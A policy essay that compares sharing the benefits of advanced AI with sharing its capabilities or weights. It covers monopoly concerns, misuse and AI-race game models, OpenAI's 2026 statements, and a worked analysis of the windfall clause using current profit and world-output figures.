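# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI Instead of Its Capabilities

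## What can be shared, and which worries about monopoly it might answer

In AI policy, benefit sharing means giving other people money, services or results that come from an AI model while the owner keeps the model. A company might pay part of its profits into a public fund, sell the model's work at a discount in poor countries, or give away a medicine that the model helped to find. Capability sharing means giving others the model itself, or the means to build or run an equally capable one under their own control. Public promises often don't make clear which of the two is on offer. For example, OpenAI's charter puts "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its own, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.

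### How an owner can sell a model's work and keep the model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it using a program that processes enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it.

The *Glossary* of the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, distinguishes several sets of weights for one model: those from the first long stage of training, those that developers save along the way, and those of later, refined versions. Much of a model's skill and most of its behavior toward users come from the later refinement, so a contractual promise to hand over "the weights" means little unless it names the version.

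An owner can sell a model's work without handing over its weights. A customer types into an app, or the customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for communication between programs. The model produces the answer on computers that the owner runs or rents, and the owner charges a subscription or a fee based on the amount of text that goes in and out. Similarly, a patient who pays a laboratory for a blood test gets the result without acquiring the machine.

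Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Offering access as a service lets the owner sell use of the same model many times. It also gives the owner a good deal of power over each customer, because the owner can refuse a request, change the price, replace the model or close the account. Such access is revocable, meaning that the giver can withdraw it without the recipient's consent.

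Sharing a model's outputs can also share some of its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so a customer who buys enough answers may gain some of the teacher's ability. Owners therefore have a reason to care who their customers are, not just whether they pay.

### Six things an owner can share

What an owner can share runs from money, which carries no say over the model, to the decisions about the model themselves.

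Sharing profits is at the near end of the range. The owner pays cash or hands over company shares, and the recipient can spend the proceeds on anything. Dennis and colleagues see this flexibility as the main attraction of sharing profits. Examples include the windfall clause, a firm's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large, and the public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. A share can carry both economic rights (dividends and value) and voting rights (a say in the company's decisions), and a fund may receive the economic rights without the voting rights.

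An owner can also share finished results. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug-discovery model. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and it could help someone find new toxins for chemical weapons. A designated user could run it in a controlled setting while the medicines go to anyone who needs them. Patients would keep the medicine whatever the owner did next, but they would have no say in which diseases the model worked on.

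With service access, the recipient chooses what to ask the model. Bengio and colleagues rank the usual forms of access: a single app, as with the image generator Midjourney; an API, which lets customers build the model into their own products; and an API that also permits fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own data. All three count as closed because the owner keeps the weights. The owner also decides which models to sell, so recipients may not get its most advanced one. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in June 2026 but kept tight limits on Mythos, the more advanced model of which Fable was a restricted version, because of fears about cyberattacks.

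Benefit sharing becomes capability sharing when a developer hands over a model's weights. No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and anyone who downloads one can run it on private machines, adapt it to a minority language, keep sensitive data under their own control, and remove its safeguards.

Transferring a model to licensed bodies is a middle option between offering an API and releasing the model for public download. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a frontier project run by the United States and its allies, with two ways to share its model. Users in every member state could connect to a central API, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed body in each state, which would adapt it and sell access at home. The second approach gives each licensed body a real share of control,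 while everyone else still has only API access. It works only if the licensed bodies can keep the model secure. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to academic researchers and others case by case, and Seger and colleagues note that the weights leaked onto the open internet a week later.

The next option is to share the means of developing AI, which Dennis and colleagues list as computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications across borders, so that developing countries can skip stages of technological growth. A country with all four of the ingredients Dennis and colleagues list could build its own model and then the next one, whereas a downloaded model becomes outdated. But each ingredient is of little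 use without the others, so chips do not help a country whose engineers have all emigrated. How computing power is shared also matters. A country keeps donated chips, but a cloud provider, which rents out machines over the internet, can cut off a grant of computing time as easily as it can revoke an API key. In that respect, a cloud subsidy is less secure for the recipient than a downloaded model.

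The last thing that can be shared is decisions about the model: who may use it and for what, at what price, and when the owner may withhold it. Lawmakers, an international body or a citizens' assembly chosen by lot could take part in these decisions, and the weights could stay in the same data centre. Of all the forms of sharing, this one most directly affects exclusive control, where an owner alone decides how a model is used, altered, priced and withheld. An owner who publishes a model's weights still decides alone about the next model, and about what to do privately with this one. But sharing decisions reduces exclusive control only if the decisions bind the owner, since an advisory panel that the owner may ignore lets others do little more than give opinions.

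### Two classifications, and a phrase with opposite meanings

Seger and colleagues wrote their paper because companies such as Stability AI, Meta and Microsoft were all promising to "democratise AI" but meant different things by it. They distinguish four meanings. Democratising use makes the tools available to more people, and democratising development lets more people help design and build them. Democratising profits spreads the money that goes to the organisations that control AI, and democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants the benefits of very advanced AI, access to it and its governance to be widely shared, which are at least three separate goals under this classification.

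The four kinds of democratisation can conflict. If a public wants access to a dangerous model restricted, restricting it makes governance more democratic but development less so. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence in such cases. They argue that wider access to a technology is not good in itself; its value depends on whether the people it affects want it, and the law already restricts some medicines on that basis. By this argument, a closed model can be fully democratic if the public chose to close it, but if the company made that choice alone, a generous dividend does not make the model democratic. It remains hard to say which public should decide, because existing democratic institutions stop at national borders, as Seger and colleagues concede, while the effects of a frontier model cross them.

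Dennis and colleagues start from a different problem, the gap between countries that build advanced AI and countries that do not. They define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's "economic or broader societal benefits", and they divide it by stages of production:

- sharing resources, the inputs from which developers make models;
- sharing access to finished systems, through apps, APIs or open models;
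- sharing financial proceeds, such as company profits or tax revenue.

The two schemes agree on little except profits. Seger and colleagues treat sharing weights as a way to democratise development, while Dennis and colleagues classify open models as a form of access, alongside chatbots. Seger and colleagues rank governance highest, whereas Dennis and colleagues mention it near the end as a possible additional form of sharing. Neither scheme has a separate category for finished results.

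Dennis and colleagues count both open weights and computing power as benefit sharing. Under their definition, a government that publishes a model for anyone to download is sharing benefits, and so is a company that keeps its model private and pays out a dividend. Two legislators could therefore vote for the same resolution on "AI benefit sharing" with opposite aims, one to open the models and the other to keep them closed. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is broader still and groups the redistribution of gains, the transfer of technology, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities under one heading.

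One of the motives for benefit-sharing that Dennis and colleagues examine is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit. Money alone does not provide that, which is a reason to define the term broadly. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distrust the term itself, arguing that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" leaves out the extraction that produced the profits. For parties negotiating an actual offer, the narrow sense, in which the owner keeps the model, is safer because it forces them to write down what will be transferred.

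### Five concerns about an AI monopoly

A monopoly in advanced AI would mean one owner with a model so far ahead that customers had no adequate substitute. People have at least five different worries about such a monopoly.

One owner may take most of the income from advanced AI. If a single foreign firm's model replaced a country's call centre staff, money that employers there now pay in wages would go abroad as fees. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said it would be a failure if most of AI's value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast.

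The owner may also set high prices. The only supplier of a model that reads hospital scans could double its fee once the hospitals had let their radiologists go. Dennis and colleagues attribute the fall in the price of using AI models up to early 2025 to competition and gains in efficiency, and warn that further falls may depend on the market staying competitive. Monopoly pricing is a different problem from poverty. In January 2025, even with several firms competing, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A discount for poor users would help them afford AI but would not limit the owner's power over prices.

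The third concern is shutting out rivals, which has already happened on a small scale. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut Windsurf off from almost all of its Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). Windsurf's product competed with Anthropic's coding tool. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf coped partly by offering its users a Google model at a discount, which it could not have done under a monopoly.

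A fourth concern is that people and governments may come to depend on a model in their work and then lose access to it. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, because that was the only way to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic had objected to the order and told AP that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible. So customers can lose a service even when the company wants to keep providing it, and a company's promise of uninterrupted supply does not bind its government.

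Finally, the owner may gain political or military power. A firm whose model could find software flaws faster than anyone could repair them might arm one government and refuse another. Dennis and colleagues describe a slower route, in which a country comes to rely on a foreign model for its public services and the state behind the model then threatens to withdraw it unless the country changes a policy. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended his company's decision to release its models openly by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues observe that he did not say who should make such a major decision.

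The table lists the answers that supporters of each of the six forms of sharing could give to these concerns, without assessing whether those answers hold. A dash means that the form has no answer of its own.

| What the owner shares | Income | Prices | Rivals | Dependence | Political or military power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Others receive part of the owner's gains | Recipients have more money to pay with | – | Money can buy alternatives, if any exist | States that lag behind have less reason to race |
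| Finished results | Others receive value in kind, such as medicines | The owner gives results away or sells them cheaply | – | Recipients keep what they already have | – |
| Service access | Users earn more with the model's help | Subsidies and discounts lower the cost | Other firms can build products on the model | – | Others gain defensive tools, for example against cyberattacks |
| Weights | Others can earn money by running the model | Many hosts compete to run the same model | Rivals can adapt the model | Nobody can recall a copy | More than one party holds the model |
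| Means of development | New developers win part of the industry | More models compete | Rivals can train their own models | Countries can build what they need | More states can match the leader |
| Decisions about the model | Outsiders help decide how to divide the gains | Outsiders can cap prices | Outsiders can require equal terms for competitors | Outsiders can forbid sudden withdrawal | Outsiders can veto dangerous uses |

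## Reasons to share the benefits and keep the model closed

A country or public body that accepts money or services in place of a model gives up the chance to run, inspect and alter it. The first decision in designing an arrangement is therefore whether there are good reasons to leave the model with its owner. The strongest are the risks of misuse and of a race between rivals. A more practical reason is that many recipients couldn't run a frontier model if they had it.

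### Misuse, and weights that nobody can recall

A model might be able to find flaws in a water utility's software and write programs that exploit them. An owner who sells it only as a service can train it to refuse such work, screen requests and answers with a second program, and close an account that turns out to belong to a criminal gang. If these measures fail, the owner can withdraw the model. None of this works against someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model unseen, without its safeguards.

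Starting with a restricted service keeps the owner's options open, which matters most when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is. If the fears turn out to be exaggerated, the owner can publish the weights a year later. But once the weights are published, the owner can do nothing about the copies, even if the model proves dangerous. Even a fairly small chance of serious harm can therefore justify waiting, provided that little is lost by the delay.

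Prominent supporters of open models concede that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. Both concessions appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signers include OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find and repair weaknesses first. They add that closed models can suffer break-ins or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

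A utility's security staff could use a closed model through an API, which weakens the argument that defenders need open weights. The argument is stronger for organisations that can't send their data to someone else's computers. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* gives the example of governments whose data may not leave the country. The argument about break-ins is a good one, because thieves who steal a closed model have the weights while the public still doesn't. The safety case for keeping a model closed therefore depends on how well its owner can protect it.

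Another reply is that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and that restrictions should be a last resort because they "demand confident evidence". Licensing and liability rules favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they can control how customers use their models. There have also been false alarms before. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls that worry misplaced in retrospect.

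One false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one, and waiting for proof of harm makes little sense when nobody can undo a release. But those who want openness shouldn't bear the whole burden of proof, since an owner who profits from exclusive control can always imagine a misuse. A legislator could ask the owner to name the dangerous capability, show the tests that found it, and say what result would permit release. The misuse argument would then justify withholding particular models only while the danger lasts, and wouldn't apply to a model whose abilities anyone can already get elsewhere.

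### Recipients who could not run the model

Open weights are expensive to use, even though they are free to copy. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) contrasts them with an ordinary software library, which runs on a common computer. Serving a large model to many people takes continuous access to specialised chips, software to coordinate the machines, and staff to monitor costs. Research grants sometimes pay for training models but seldom for running them. As a result, even open-weight models "often remain inert for most users". A health ministry with two engineers and no data centre might benefit more from a subsidised account for a hosted model than from downloaded weights.

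When a recipient lacks chips and engineers, it makes sense to ask what it can use, but the shortage is a poor reason to keep a model closed. A university or a local cloud company could run the model for the ministry, which could move it to another host if the price rose. The signers of the letter published by Microsoft expect open weights to create this kind of competition among suppliers of computing as well as among developers. A donor can also pay for chips and engineers along with the model.

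Closed services have practical limits too, because people need a device and a reliable connection to use them. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries with few computers and poor internet coverage may therefore gain less from AI. A clinic whose connection fails every afternoon may get more use from a small open model on a local machine than from a frontier model hosted abroad.

### How a promised share could calm a race

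The racing argument concerns competition between developers rather than misuse by outsiders. Two companies might both prefer to spend six more months testing, yet each launches early because it fears that the other will. If the loser could count on a good share of the winner's gains, both would have less reason to hurry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a simple model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1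 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Consider the case in which no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the project succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. Against that, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

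s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

Where the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions.

With two teams, µ at 1, complete enmity and no promise to the loser, s is 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If each team promises in advance to give the loser benefits worth some fraction of the prize, the loser's payoff rises, which lowers e.

| Benefit promised to the loser | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
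|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A tenth of the prize | 0.9 | 0.56 | 44% |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Half | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These figures assume that sharing the benefit costs the winner nothing, which might be nearly true of a design for a medicine. If the winner instead pays a quarter of the prize in cash, the same reasoning gives a 25% chance of disaster rather than 33%, because the payment makes losing more bearable and also makes winning less attractive. The argument applies to firms too, and gives them one reason to sign a windfall clause before anyone knows who will win.

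The formula also applies to sharing the means of development. If a third team joins and enmity stays at 1, s falls to 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. By this reasoning, paying a dividend to a country outside the race is harmless, but giving it something that turns it into another racer is dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking.

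How much a real promise would lower e depends on what the loser fears. A quarter of the winner's profits might reassure a company that fears bankruptcy, but it would not reassure a state that fears the winner's weapons. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the choice facing states as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risks of very advanced AI, and its model suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Verification might also make a race more dangerous if inspectors publish how far each side has come, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when teams don't know one another's capabilities.

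### When shared technology draws a laggard in

Sharing technology with a rival, unlike giving it money, changes what the rival can do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a risky technology, such as an autonomous weapon. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time. In every round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More capable versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At any given capability, a state with more knowledge runs less risk of disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states would rather lose than share a disaster.

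A single attempt by the laggard, the state that is behind, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it stays out. While it is behind, an attempt has a 2% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. After the leader shares what it knows, the laggard can deploy something equally capable but better understood, with a 12% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. Either way, there is an 87% chance that nothing comes of the attempt and the laggard loses. The two disaster risks come from one of the illustrations by Stafford and colleagues, whose full contest runs over many rounds.

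| The laggard's choice | Value if e = 0.5 | Value if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | −0.500 | −0.900 |
| Try while behind | −0.545 | −0.893 |
| Try after catching up | −0.445 | −0.793 |

With moderate enmity (e = 0.5), the laggard stays out while it is behind, because competing is worth less to it than letting the leader win. Once it has caught up, competing is worth more, so it enters. The shared knowledge made the technology safer in the laggard's hands, but the laggard now poses a 1% risk of disaster, up from zero.

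With bitter enmity (e = 0.9), the help has the opposite effect. The laggard is desperate enough to try even while it is behind, at an 11% risk of disaster, and catching up cuts that risk to 1%. In the full model, too, a close race is safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of success with the technology it already has. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this. In its simplified race game, players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, though a government with an army and an electorate may not behave as they did.

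The racing argument therefore favours closed models in some rivalries and not in others. It is a weak argument against giving a model to a country that has no prospect of joining the race. But a developer can't publish weights for that country alone, because a rival can download them the same day. Where a race is the main worry, this is a reason to prefer a transfer to chosen recipients over open release. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow gaps between great powers. Reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may do more good than changing those gaps.

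### Why would anyone believe the winner?

Michel Justen proposed in 2024 that the United States use the benefits of advanced AI to win international agreements. In one version, the United States shares benefits with states that join a safe development coalition and accept its rules. An ally might get monitored use of a private frontier model and, in return, act at home to stop AI weapons from spreading. Another version would protect the American lead to give the leading project time for safety work. A rival might receive specialised models useful mainly for defence in exchange for halting certain high-risk development and not stealing the weights of American models. The general models on offer could be one to three generations old, and the United States could monitor their use, slow them down or cut off access.

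Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which would include handing over frontier weights or giving another state a veto over how the United States uses its most advanced models. Justen acknowledges that benefits alone might not be enough if the United States wanted China to stop its own most advanced work, because China would give up its programme while the United States kept the power to break the agreement.

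Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show why such a promise can fail from the start. A leader offers yearly payments to a laggard that stops racing. The gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer catch up. The leader then gains nothing by paying, so it stops. The laggard can foresee this, so it rejects the offer. Paying everything in advance doesn't help unless some outside power enforces the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

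They find that a leader can sometimes do better by sharing technology. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on one older discovery, and in return the laggard does no research of its own on the dangerous technology. The gap stays the same, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The gap has to be the right size. In one of their examples, the bargain works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one behind, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers to keep its knowledge. Help can be stabilising here because the laggard holds back in exchange for it. The technology race in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has no such exchange, so help can be dangerous there.

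This result supports keeping the frontier model closed, since the leader shares only older knowledge, but it also suggests that a promise of money is least believable when the stakes are highest. Justen suggests several remedies, including formal treaties, small reversible steps on both sides, and having a neutral party hold valuables that a state forfeits if it cheats. In an early phase, China might pause some of its frontier work without dismantling its programme. These remedies work while the leader still has something to fear from breaking its word. Justen concedes that a large enough lead in AI could remove that fear, and leaves the problem open.

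This gives the weaker side in a negotiation reason to seek benefits that arrive early and can't be withdrawn, and to keep the engineers and chips it would need to resume its AI programme. The stronger side has to worry that some states may speed up their programmes to get a better offer if they learn that Washington rewards restraint.

### What markets may deliver anyway

All these arguments assume that benefits won't spread unless someone arranges it, but Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that they will spread on their own. Software crosses borders more easily than machinery, and companies want to sell to poorer countries with growing populations and rising incomes. In January 2025, only seven UN member states, including China and Russia, were wholly excluded from ChatGPT. A treaty promising the other members access to a chatbot would have given them little they couldn't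 already buy.

Benefit sharing is a weaker bargaining tool when the benefits are already on sale, because a state won't give up a weapons programme in return for something it can buy. But companies have less reason to serve people who can't pay, and a market may take years to reach places with poor infrastructure. States also can't buy a model that its owner has decided not to sell, and that may be the model that matters to states worried about their security. A fair test of any offer is to compare it with what recipients would have had without it, and when. A pledge to keep selling subscriptions adds nothing by this test, whereas a discount could bring an AI tutor to rural schools five years earlier than the market would.

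### OpenAI's two statements of 2026

OpenAI has argued both for and against sharing a model's benefits instead of the model itself. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, released in April 2026 as a starting point for discussion, grants that some systems may need controls for safety. But it argues that broad participation in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful ...", and that people need AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy and gives them more control over their own lives. Gardels quotes the passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

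In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's plan in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that in a good future a small number of institutions can't "control most of the capability and most of the upside". In their view, many people, companies and countries should be able to build with AI and hold power, as well as benefit from it.

The two positions are compatible up to a point, because the April passage is mainly about taking part in the economy and the June one is about who holds power over it. A bookkeeper can earn a good living with last year's model. If the public's models are nearly as good as the ones held back, most of the world's AI capability can be widely shared even though a few systems stay closed. Altman's principles, published between the two statements, suggest how the company might combine the two positions. He foresees periods of trading "some empowerment for more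 resilience", and says that AI companies alone shouldn't make the key decisions about AI. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the April paper, similarly proposes audits for a narrow set of highly capable models and formal ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. Together, these texts describe temporary restrictions on a few models, with outsiders involved in the decisions.

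The fit no longer holds if the gap between public and private models grows. Altman and Pachocki also want to build an automated AI researcher, and they report an internal belief that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. A company could keep its best model private and use it to build a better one, while everyone else received a useful chatbot and payments from a public wealth fund. That would satisfy the April passage and spread some of the upside, but it would leave most of the capability with one institution, which the June statement rules out. In July, OpenAI also signed the letter warning that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models compounds the risk.

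OpenAI can therefore defend sharing a dangerous model's benefits instead of access to it without contradicting itself, but only as a temporary measure. Neither the April passage nor the June statement limits how far or for how long the public's models may fall behind, so a government negotiating with the company would need to get both limits in writing.

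## Setting a profit share that binds: the windfall clause

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits by contract came from researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, with OpenAI among the funders. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits grow to a substantial share of the world economy. The researchers present the design as a starting point and aren't very confident that firms should adopt it, but it is specific enough for a drafter to work through term by term.

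### The parties and the measure of profit

The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning such profits. A university or a government could sign too, but O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies because they lead the field. The contract should bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Otherwise a company could avoid the clause by putting its model in a subsidiary that hadn't signed.

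The other party is a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues describe three kinds. A grant-making fund would have expert managers who pay for cost-effective projects to improve people's welfare. A trust would hold the money for all living people as equal beneficiaries. An "AI for Good" fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. The choice affects who can hold the distributor to account if it misuses the money. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can do this themselves. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing funds, and has little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that the fund's charter give an outside party the right to inspect its work and sue its managers.

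Profit means income before income taxes in the whole corporate group's accounts. The clause compares it with gross world product, the output of all countries that year, as estimated by a named body such as the World Bank. The comparison keeps the clause aimed at exceptional wealth. A yearly profit of $1 trillion would be extraordinary today but might not be in 2060 if AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

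### The windfall function with current figures

The windfall function is the schedule that sets the share of profit a firm owes at each level of profit. The illustrative version in the report has four bands, like those of an income tax:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share owed on the profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

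Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a firm that earns an extra dollar always keeps part of it. If the total amount owed jumped at some profit level, firms would have a reason to hold their profits just below that level. The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to start payments early, so that the distributor gains experience while the sums are small and the firm can't easily argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

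For a profit P between 1% and 10% of world output Y, the firm owes

0.01 × 0.009Y + 0.2 × (P − 0.01Y)

In October 2025, the IMF forecast that world output in 2026 would be about $124 trillion, so the bands now begin at $124 billion, $1.24 trillion and $12.4 trillion.

| Yearly profit | Amount owed | Share of total profit |
|---|---|---|
| A loss (OpenAI) | Nothing | – |
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
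| $261 billion (Nvidia) | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.24 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.48 trillion | $259 billion | 10% |
| $12.4 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, had net income of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or 0.21% of world output. Nvidia would owe somewhat more than $1.4 billion, because the clause counts profit before tax and net income is measured after tax. In 2018 O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the 0.1% line, the state oil firm Saudi Aramco, while Apple was at 0.06%.

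OpenAI would owe nothing until its yearly profit exceeded $124 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Yet OpenAI has some of the most capable models in the world and decides who may use them, for what and at what price. A firm's payment depends on its profits, not on how capable its models are, so a government that wanted income from the AI boom would need highly profitable suppliers such as Nvidia to sign, as well as frontier model developers.

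### Why directors might lawfully sign

Directors must act in their company's interests, so a promise to give away a fifth of some future profits could seem to invite a shareholder lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues examine the question mainly under the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts usually defer to directors who expect a gift to benefit the company, even if the benefit is as intangible as goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable, and the courts use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

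O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, an absurd sum for a company of that size to pay its chief, but almost nobody could have known they would be worth so much when Facebook granted them.

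"The Windfall Clause" also estimates the expected cost to a firm. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, that obligation has a present value of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the firm might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less risk of punitive taxes or expropriation.

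This defence weakens as the windfall comes closer. If a firm had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost by the same calculation would be about $170 billion, which few boards could justify spending on goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that firms will be less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and treat a signature as mild evidence that a firm doesn't expect a windfall soon. Firms that sign readily may therefore be less likely than others to ever owe money under the clause.

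Once a board has signed, shareholders would have about three years to challenge the decision. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel an innocent recipient's contract rights. Even a promise of a pure gift can bind the giver if other people reasonably act on it, for instance by setting up a fund to receive the money. However, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a court could depart from precedent for such a novel contract. They also looked briefly at China and found that company law there requires firms to bear social responsibilities, but that nobody can enforce the provision.

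### When rivals gain by signing

Lawful or not, a firm needs a reason to sign. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, look for one in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where firms give up more safety (s) to get ahead the greater the enmity (e) between them. In this version the firms learn one another's capabilities before they choose how much safety to give up. If the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ, its safety is

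s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes the most risk.

Under the clause, the winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Firms may care about those causes less than about their own profits, so Bova and colleagues add a number d for how much they dislike giving the money away. At d = 0 a firm values the donation as highly as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause lowers the value of winning from 1 to 1 − τd, and it lowers enmity to

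e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the winner gives everything away (τ = 1), enmity falls to zero. Nobody gains by being the winner, so nobody has a reason to cut safety.

In the main example, there are two firms, e is 0.5, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. Without a clause, the race ends in disaster 23% of the time, and a firm that doesn't yet know its position has an expected payoff of 0.58. If both firms pledge the whole prize, the risk disappears and each gets 1 − d. A firm therefore gains by signing if d is no more than 0.42, meaning that seeing the prize go to good causes is worth at least 58% as much to it as winning.

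Signing the clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With complete enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 1, two thirds of races end in disaster without a clause. A firm would then gain by signing even if it valued the donations only a sixth as much as winning. Having more competitors also makes signing more attractive.

These results depend on very large pledges. Under the windfall function of O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output gives away about a tenth of them. If τ is 0.1 and d is 0.4, the chance of disaster in the main example falls only from 23% to 22%. A clause mild enough for a board to accept might raise a lot of money but do almost nothing to make a race safer.

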